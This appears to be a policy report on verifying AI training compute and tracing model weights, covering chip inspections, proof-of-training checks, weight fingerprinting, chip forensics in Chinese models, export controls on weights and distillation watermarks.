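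The developer meanwhile keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in the order the model processed them, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, saved at intervals. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs, but would have to keep them until the inspectors had finished, and a single checkpoint can take up terabytes. They would need transcripts for small runs too, because inspectors can't tell from one shard how large its run was.

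Inspectors then pick chips at random from the directory of chip owners. They visit the chips or have the servers sent to a neutral site, then check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the developer has to supply the transcript of a training run that would have produced the hashed shard.

The inspectors still need to check whether the transcript is true. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they recompute only a few stretches. For example, they might load the checkpoint from step 40,000, train it on the data listed for the next 1,000 steps, and compare the result with the developer's checkpoint from step 41,000. Small hardware effects make every run slightly different, so the inspectors must allow a margin of error. Shavit took this test from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues proposed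 in 2021 for showing who had trained a model.

Recomputing three out of 100 stretches of a training run takes about 3% of the original computation. But if the developer made false declarations about ten of the stretches, three chosen at random will include at least one of those ten only about 27% of the time. Inspectors therefore need other clues about which stretches to recompute.

Few developers would give a government their data and weights. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, and later loads the real files onto the cluster. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, recomputes the chosen stretches and reports whether the transcript passed. It could also run safety tests on the finished weights. Nobody has built such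 a cluster for two rival governments, and each would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to copy the files.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer used 1% of the registered chips for a run that it did not declare. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being one of the others, so the probability that 300 inspections find at least one chip from the hidden run is

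1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Inspecting one chip from the run is enough to find it, because the chip's log contains the hash of a shard that the developer cannot match to any permitted run. The calculation assumes that every chip in the run has logged a shard. If chips log shards at random, once every ten days on average, about 95% of them will have logged at least one after 30 days. This lowers the chance of finding the run only slightly, to about 94%.

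The same 300 inspections are enough whether a run uses 1% of 10,000 chips or 1% of a million. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so catching it takes more inspections. A run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations would keep some 4,000 H100s busy for a year. Shavit calculated that a 90% chance of catching such a run would take about 60 inspections a year for an owner with 100,000 chips and about 6,000 for an owner with ten million.

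These figures apply to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A run that barely exceeds the limit leaves few snapshots from after it became illegal. To catch every run above 10^26 operations, a regulator should therefore plan its inspections around a limit of 5 × 10^25.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system that would catch training runs of 10^25 operations. It would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each could do 1,000. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply about 22 million at the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.5 times in 2026, as chip sales have been doing, the system would now need more than 400 inspectors, or about 40 if the limit were 10^26 operations.

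#### Chips outside the register

Inspectors can pick only chips that are in the register. If 80% of the hidden run's chips were missing from it, the rest would make up 0.2% of the registered chips instead of 1%, and 300 inspections would find at least one of them only 45% of the time. If none of the run's chips were in the register, inspectors would never find the run this way.

Many chips could be missing. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than 160 times the 4,000 H100s in Shavit's example.

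Some registered chips would go unlogged too. Data-centre chips also do work such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way for firmware to tell this apart from training a model. He therefore expected governments to exempt some chips at first and press owners to reduce the number of exempt chips over time. While exemptions remained, the inspections would show only that nobody had used the monitored chips for a forbidden run.

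### Proving which data a model learned from

Shavit left open whether inspectors could reliably recognise a false transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents several tests for this and reports the results of trying them on real models.

One test is cheap enough to apply to every stretch of a run. A language model predicts a piece of text a little better just after training on it, and this advantage gradually fades. The researchers measured it as

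memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the text being tested,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. Suppose the loss on unseen text is 3.00 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on a declared batch of data falls from 2.99 to 2.94. Memorisation of that batch has risen from 0.01 to 0.06, which fits the claim that the developer used the batch between those checkpoints. If it had not risen, the inspectors would have a reason to recompute that stretch.

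The researchers also wanted to stop a developer from inventing a different history for a finished model. Their protocol therefore requires the starting weights and the order of the data to come from a random-number generator seeded from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer later declares a dataset that differs by a single bit, the order of all the data changes and no longer matches the checkpoints.

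#### What the tests found

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion weights from Pythia, a family of open models. On average, memorisation of a given piece of data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on it.

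The memorisation test was good at detecting when a developer had used less data than it declared. Using 1% of the data, it could distinguish an honestly declared stretch of training from one in which the researchers had left out 5% of the declared text, and this held across 20 repetitions. It could not detect undeclared extra data, because an inspector has no copy of that data to test. Recomputing the stretch did detect it, since the weights came out measurably different when the researchers had secretly added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code.

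The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run, not counting any recomputed stretches. This is a small fraction, but for a run of 10^26 operations, the tests would still take 1,000 H100s more than five weeks.

The results come from very small models. The GPT-2 run took roughly 6.5 × 10^18 operations, about 15 million times fewer than the American thresholds. Memorisation became clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it also seemed weaker near the end of training. The tests do not detect small additions of data, so they cannot yet show that a developer used no copyrighted books or planted no hidden behaviour in the model.

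The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The developer has to fix the order of the data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning much of the data consists of the model's own attempts at problems, which don't exist at that point. Inspectors could therefore check the main run but have no equivalent test for the later training that California's law also counts.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the protocol currently gives inspectors the data, the code and all the checkpoints. Inspectors also need hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, which could be hard to get if a developer uses chips of its own design.

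### Registers of chip use and other checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys other ways to find out what chips are doing. Some use a data centre's records, and others use equipment that measures the chips. The table gives the paper's estimates of how many years of development each method needed.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it could reveal |
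|---|---|---|---|
| Low-detail register of chip use | What the operator says each job was | Cloud companies already have much of the data | Which projects a company has, and their size |
| Register of training transcripts, with partial recomputation | That a declared run happened as described | Register: under a year; recomputation: one to five years, tried only on small models | Data, code and weights, if the trusted cluster leaks |
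| Signed compute counts | How much a chip has calculated, but not for what purpose | Counters and signing keys exist; tamper-resistant meters do not | How busy the chips are |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Works on data from cooperative users | Patterns of power and network use |
| Guarantee processor | Whether a chip's work matches the declaration or breaks a rule | Two to five years; no working prototype | Little in principle, but the processor can see sensitive data |

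#### Low-detail and high-detail registers

In a low-detail register, a data centre lists each job, its size, the model and project it belonged to, and whether it trained a model or ran one. Cloud companies already keep some of this information for billing, but not for jobs run at other companies or on a developer's own chips. Scher and Thiergart think such a register gives only weak assurance, because nobody recomputes any of the work to check the entries.

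A high-detail register contains the full transcripts that Shavit proposed. Scher and Thiergart thought data centres could start keeping these records within a year, but using them safely is harder. The trusted cluster would have to protect the weights and code of leading models, which might be among a government's most closely guarded secrets in a conflict between countries. They estimated that such a cluster could take up to six years to develop and might need new chips.

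They also point out that access can make up for missing technology. If a developer let inspectors read its code and watch it run, the inspectors could identify a large training run today without new hardware. They might have to live on site and have little contact with home, to keep them from passing on what they saw.

#### Counting operations

To rule out a hidden run, a data centre would have to show that its declared work left too little computing power for one. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s. In 90 days, they could perform at most about 7.7 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers. If inspectors have verified one run of 3 × 10^25, the remaining capacity would be more than four times the EU's threshold.

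The chips probably ran at less than half their full speed, and the unexplained computing power never existed. A meter on each chip could test this. If the meters recorded 3.1 × 10^25 operations in total, only 10^24 would remain unexplained.

O'Gara and colleagues describe such a meter, which would count operations or clock cycles in a protected part of the chip and sign the total, as in attestation. A regulator could then add up the totals without seeing the model. The regulator would also need to know which chips had worked together, since a developer could otherwise submit counts from only some of them.

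Even when a developer is honest, the number of operations its chips performed may not match the number it declared, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would have to decide whether repetition explained the extra operations or the developer had used them for something else.

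H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Engineers designed these to find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them useful mainly when the owner cooperates. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

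#### Recognising training from outside

A large training run keeps many chips busy for weeks, with steady power use and heavy data traffic between them. Software can learn to recognise these patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using data such as recordings from MIT's Supercloud, a shared computing system.

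As with the alerts on European medicine packs, false alarms could still outnumber real ones. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs were AI training and the classifier mislabelled 5% of each kind of job, only about one in six flagged jobs would be training. Researchers have also not systematically tested these classifiers on users who try to disguise their jobs.

Scher and Thiergart suggested a more specific comparison. An inspector would read the code for a permitted job once and record the job's power and network use while it ran. After that, the inspector would watch only the measurements, and ask to see the code again if the measurements changed. Scher and Thiergart thought this method could be ready in less than two years. It would expose the developer's code only briefly, but a company that often changed its software would need repeated visits.

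They were also optimistic about limits on the connections between chips. If an operator grouped its chips into small pods with slow links between them, it could use the pods to answer users' questions, but training a large model across them would be inefficient. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. But the limits could slow permitted work with images and video, and better methods for training over slow connections would make the limits less useful.

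#### Guarantee processors

A guarantee processor is a small separate computer that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it. In the designs that Scher and Thiergart discuss, the processor and the chip are inside a sealed enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor could count operations, save shards of the weights for comparison with a transcript, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with.

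Adding such a processor to existing servers could be quicker than redesigning the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be ready for this in less than two years. As of April 2026, though, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed guarantee processors, secure on-chip meters and proof of training in the research stage. It also notes that nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another processor.

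Existing chips offer some of the necessary protection. Nvidia's H100 can run code in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read, which Nvidia sells as a security feature for cloud customers. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this feature does not work for jobs that use several GPUs, and the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia has suggested that a later generation of chips will support such jobs.

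A guarantee processor could also enforce rules by stopping the chip, which raises the same objections as a kill switch. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could shut down another country's chips.

#### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that countries could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Some versions of the external devices could work with chips already in use, but engineers still have to develop and test the devices for this purpose.

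Combining checks helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If three such checks each miss 30% of violations, less than 3% of violations will escape all three. But if the checks all rely on the same incomplete register of chips, a violation on unregistered chips will escape all of them. Employees are useful here because they can report a data centre that is not on any list.

Whistleblowers and interviews also need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the organisation, which is hard to measure in advance. Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent the checks on and around the chips until researchers make substantial progress.

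### Training spread over many sites

Most of these checks are easier when a large run takes place in a few large data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) studies what would happen if a developer used many small sites instead. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international treaty to restrict large training runs.

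Rahman's simulation suggests that a training run split across many sites could exceed the thresholds in both EU and Californian law, even if every site were smaller than any reporting threshold that governments or researchers have proposed. Splitting a run would be less efficient than training in one place, so developers have little commercial reason to do it now, but tighter rules could give them one. A register of large computing clusters would therefore not be enough to enforce a limit on training.

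The evidence for this is partly theoretical. The largest published run of the kind Rahman modelled produced a model with about 72 billion weights and used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and extrapolated them to much larger ones. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good data and up to two years to finish. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust, because even six months would be enough to pass the thresholds, but says the exact figures above 10^26 operations are substantially uncertain.

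The table gives Rahman's ratings of possible countermeasures. They are expert judgements, since nobody has tried these measures against a real run.

| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
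| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four measures in the table and rejects the two that target the internet. A chip register does well because a less efficient run needs more chips, each of which has to be missing from the records. It is also the only measure on the list that would track individual chips wherever their owner put them.

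Whistleblower programmes work better when a run is spread across many sites, because more sites require more staff. If each person who knows about a run has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that someone reports it that year is about 18% for a team of 20 and over 99% for a team of 500. The programmes are rated low against states because a state can make its employees much less likely to report, and another country's reward programme may not be able to reach or protect them.

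Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year each. For AI, finding even one undeclared site could produce evidence that leads to the others, although inspectors would first need a reason to suspect that site.

The highest-rated measure would take years to cover most of the world's chips. Rahman notes that many chips already in use cannot support secure location checks, though the H100 prototype suggests that some could.

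## Tracing model weights

A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes when each weight is a 16-bit number, so it fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original unchanged. A thief can delete a name or licence number stored in the file without harming the model. Investigators therefore have to look for identifying features in the weights themselves or in the model's answers.

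### Hashes and signatures

The simplest identifier is a file's hash, the short fingerprint that Shavit's inspectors would compare with a training transcript. In practice, two different files will never have the same standard 256-bit hash by accident. A company can use the hash to confirm that it has downloaded exactly what the developer published, and a hosting site could compare the hash of every upload with a list of hashes of stolen models.

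A thief could get past such a list in minutes, because a tiny change to one weight alters the hash without affecting how well the model works. Honest users also change the hash whenever they fine-tune a model (train it further), compress it, or merge it with another by averaging the two sets of weights.

A digital signature, made with a secret key as in attestation, also identifies the developer. It protects users from tampered files but doesn't help find a stolen model, because the thief can remove the signature.

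### Embedded fingerprints

A developer can also hide a mark in the model's behaviour by training it to give odd answers to a few secret questions. If an unknown model gives the same answers, it probably descends from the marked one. The developer can ask the questions over the internet, without seeing the unknown model's weights. If each recipient's copy has its own secret questions, the answers can show who leaked the model.

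Such a mark can still identify a stolen copy after much of the mark has been erased. Suppose the mark consists of 20 secret answers, each of which an unrelated model would give by luck 1% of the time. If further training erases 15 of them from a stolen copy, the copy still gives five. An unrelated model would give five or more only about once in 700,000 tests.

In 2025 Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 of these fingerprints into a model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse, and the fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. Later that year, Nasery and a different group tested ten recent schemes against a dishonest host and defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. A host controls everything that passes between the questioner and the model, so it can refuse strange questions or alter suspicious answers. Embedded fingerprints are therefore better at catching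 someone who carelessly reuses a model than someone who expects the test.

### Testing for descent

Investigators can sometimes show that one model descends from another even if the developer embedded no identifying mark. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights, even if they were trained on the same text. The weights of a fine-tuned copy usually stay close to those of its parent.

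A thief can rearrange a stolen model's weights, so comparing two models' weights one by one is not enough to identify a copy. If two neurons, the units that the weights connect, swap places and keep their connections, the model's file changes but its answers stay the same. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues used this property to build a test of whether two models are related. They shuffle one model's neurons to make many equivalent versions, and measure how closely each version resembles the other model. If the models are unrelated, the original arrangement has a 1% chance of being the closest match among 100 arrangements.

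The tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models. Another version of the test matches neurons by how they respond to the same text, so it works even if someone has shuffled them. It can also find individual layers copied from one model to another, which helps with models assembled from parts of several others.

These tests need both sets of weights, which rules out a model that a company offers only as an online service. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the suspect model's responses. Models memorize text from late in their training better than text from the beginning. Because the developer shuffled its training data, an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. The developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each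 passage, and checks whether later passages tend to score higher. With 10,000 passages, the correlation between position and probability for an unrelated model would usually be within about 0.01 of zero. A correlation as high as 0.06 would occur by chance about once in a billion tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the chance of getting such a strong result by luck was around one in 100 million or less. The test therefore missed fewer than 15% of the descendants at a very strict standard of proof. The researchers could also identify a model from a few hundred tokens of its text, but only after repeating the last part of the original training on reshuffled data. A version that required less computation needed several hundred thousand tokens. Normally, only the original developer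 knows the order of its training data, so a regulator would need the developer's help or its training records.

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints a model using the random numbers from which its training starts. These numbers make even an untrained model slightly favour some tokens over others, and the researchers could still measure this bias after training. This method may matter most when someone trains a model much further. Researchers mostly test fingerprints on lightly fine-tuned models, but the paper's 2026 conference version finds that existing methods become unreliable during large-scale pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text.

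### Checkpoint forensics

Those starting numbers can also reveal the type of chip that generated them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 12, 2026), Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a non-profit research group, found that six Chinese models from four companies match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporting these chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one.

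#### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training, developers commonly use a program called PyTorch to fill a model's weights with pseudorandom numbers. These look random, but anyone with the same settings and starting number, or seed, can generate them again. The chip divides the job among many threads that run in parallel. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares the threads to people filling a row of boxes, where each person has a fixed list of numbers. If there are 48 people, the first person's numbers go in boxes 1, 49 and 97, but if there are 40, the same numbers go in boxes 1, 41 and 81.

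For a large enough job, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores:

threads = 2,048 × cores.

Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 cores, so they use 270,336 threads. The Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, while the GB200 and GB300 versions have 152 cores and use 311,296. The same seed therefore puts the numbers in different places on each type.

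Training changes most of a model's starting weights. But a model's vocabulary usually includes some tokens that never appear in the training data, and the weights for those tokens can keep their starting values exactly. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the best match to each model, then tested that match on weights he had kept out of the search.

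#### How strong the match is

With six trillion attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. DePue expected the best accidental match to be about 8 sigma (standard deviations above the random average). The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the sigma values cannot rule out a different chip that happens to use the same number of threads.

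DePue also reproduced some of the starting values on real chips. A B300 matched 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that 16 of the other rows were highly correlated and that training had partly changed the last eight. An H100 could not reproduce the V4-Flash rows, but it did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 could not. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the DeepSeek matches failed when the seed was changed by one.

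The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. This is good evidence, though a method with a 10% error rate would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained partly on GB200s, had the same 152-core pattern as Kimi K3.

| Model and company | Released | Matching chips | Company's last Hopper match before it | Estimated Blackwell chips for training |
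|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | V3, December 2024 | 1,000–1,500 |
| V4-Pro, DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | V3, December 2024 | 2,000–2,500 |
| M3, MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | M2.7, April 2026 | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | K2.5, January 2026 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash, Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | 1,100–1,650 |
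| Kimi K3.1-Pro, Moonshot AI | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | K2.5, January 2026 | No separate estimate |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models may come from only five main training runs. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has Hopper-era weights with a small newer part that matches the B200 or B300. Among the models Unemployment Labs could read, the latest from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies still match Hopper.

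The estimates of how many chips were used are much less certain than the matches. DePue divided each model's estimated training compute by what a Blackwell chip can do in two or three months at 35% of its full speed (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash). The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips, and DePue says he is not confident in these numbers.

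The best estimates for the five runs total 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwell chips. If each chip has the computing power of about two and a half H100s, that is roughly 3% of Epoch AI's middle estimate for the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The companies could therefore have trained these models with a small part of the chips suspected to have been smuggled, or with none of them if they rented chips abroad.

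#### Other explanations

AMD's MI300X has 304 cores, but an operator can set it up to use only 148 or 152. DePue tried this on a real MI300X and got the same layouts as on Blackwell. He then told the two makers apart by a small difference in how their chips do one calculation. In V4-Flash, 377 surviving values would have come out differently on the two makers' chips. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. AMD is still an unlikely explanation for them, because each company would have had to set up its chips in the same unusual way, and exports of the MI300X to China are also restricted.

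A company could also have generated the starting values on Blackwell chips and trained on other chips. That seems an odd choice for a company with enough Blackwell chips to train on, but a company that had rented only a few might do it. The pattern supports DePue's inference that the companies trained on Blackwell but doesn't prove it.

#### Where the chips were

The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them. The Decoder cites a Reuters report in which a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained a then-unreleased model on Blackwell chips, believed to be in Inner Mongolia. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand. A match with the GB300 fits the Moonshot allegation, but it would look the same wherever the company had used those chips.

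Whether the companies broke US export law depends on those missing facts. Shipping Blackwell chips to Inner Mongolia without a licence would break it, and selling them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand could too. Renting them from an independent Thai data centre was probably lawful when the companies trained these models. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* (2026) concluded in mid-November that such rentals did not seem to be illegal. The BIS rule on remote access took effect a few days later, although BIS now says an older rule already covered some of these rentals.

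Even for Hopper, the chip type does not always show whether an export was legal. The H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China, leaves the same pattern as the H800, which it could sell there until late 2023.

In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz quotes Sam Bresnick of CSET, who said in the summer that it made no sense to deny Chinese companies these chips at home but let them use the same chips in Malaysia. DePue's results can support that argument even if the companies broke no law, because the export controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can train.

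#### Replies and ways around the test

The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the four Chinese companies in the coverage it reviewed. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but has not named the researchers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites a November 14 analysis that found the public code still lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. At that point, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The tests should be fairly easy to repeat for the other models, because the weights are public and anyone can rent the chips.

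Developers can now avoid leaving this trace. The official who spoke to Reuters had expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its model. Overwriting the weights for unused tokens would remove the exact matches, though faint traces elsewhere might remain. Generating the starting values on an older chip and then training on Blackwell would be easier. DePue found no readable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek hid one. The method also doesn't work on models whose developers keep the weights private.

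### Export controls on weights

The January 2025 "AI diffusion" rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a company in India but not to publish them online.

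The rule would have relied mainly on developers to control and record their own transfers. Nobody learned how well this would work, because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* also reports that President Trump withdrew it.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department again moved to control models, this time by restricting who could use them. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to provide its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is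 Access to Fable an Export?* treats the question in its title as legally unsettled, since a user abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Two weeks later, the department let a list of companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 without a licence. Reddie (2026) reports that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list worked much like a register of approved users. Anthropic could apply it because users have to go through its servers, which someone with a copy of the weights doesn't have to do.

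#### Logging who holds a copy

The 2023 American executive order on AI required developers to tell the government who held the weights of their largest models. A fuller register could list every site with a copy, the people who can read it, and every authorised transfer. In 2024, researchers at the American research organisation RAND recommended that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. This would make a register shorter and easier to check, though the register would still miss secret copies.

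A developer could look for theft of model weights by monitoring how much data leaves its data centre, and could slow theft by limiting the daily total. Suppose the data centre sends users a million replies a day of about 4 kilobytes each, or 4 gigabytes in total. If the equipment blocked anything above 5 gigabytes a day, a thief could send out only 1 gigabyte a day unnoticed and would need about 800 days to steal an 800-gigabyte model. The limit would have to be much higher if the data centre also sent images and video, and it would not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive.

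A register of holders would not work for published weights. As Khawam points out, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Even if the developer recorded everyone who downloaded the file, any of them could pass it on. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful.

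Knowing who published a model isn't enough to know what it was built from. Cisco proposes describing a model's origins as a network that includes its training data, any earlier models whose weights it uses, and any models that produced answers for its training. Developers could record these in something like a parts list, but a developer that used someone else's model without permission would probably leave that model off.

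### Distillation leaves no copied file

Distillation is the hardest kind of copying to trace, because the developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher, without copying its weights. The new model has its own starting values and often a different design, so its hash will not match the teacher's, and a test that compares the two sets of weights should correctly show them to be unrelated.

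In its answers, a distilled model might repeat phrases its teacher uses often, or even call itself by its teacher's name. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and a developer can collect some of it without meaning to.

Watermarks can provide stronger evidence. The company that runs the teacher makes it slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern, too subtle for readers to notice. A model trained on enough of the teacher's text will pick up the same preference. In 2024 Sander and colleagues detected this preference with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the text used for fine-tuning was watermarked. They needed access to the suspect model's weights. In 2025 Pan and colleagues removed the inherited pattern, for example by paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training on them.

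Even a clear watermark would not show how much the model had gained from the answers, or who had collected them, since a developer may have bought them from a third party. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly helped Kimi K3 but was far from the whole explanation for its performance. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind, who thought the results seemed impossible to explain through distillation alone. Both judgements are based on how well the model performs, which is poor evidence of where it learned its answers.

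The uncertainty matters because some US officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. The best evidence of distillation would probably come from the customer records of the company whose model was allegedly distilled. The company might notice hundreds of new accounts asking similar questions and paying with the same card. A careful customer would be harder to spot, because the requests can be spread across many accounts. Collecting a billion tokens at 1,000 tokens an answer takes a million requests, which is only about 33 a day for each of 1,000 accounts over a month.
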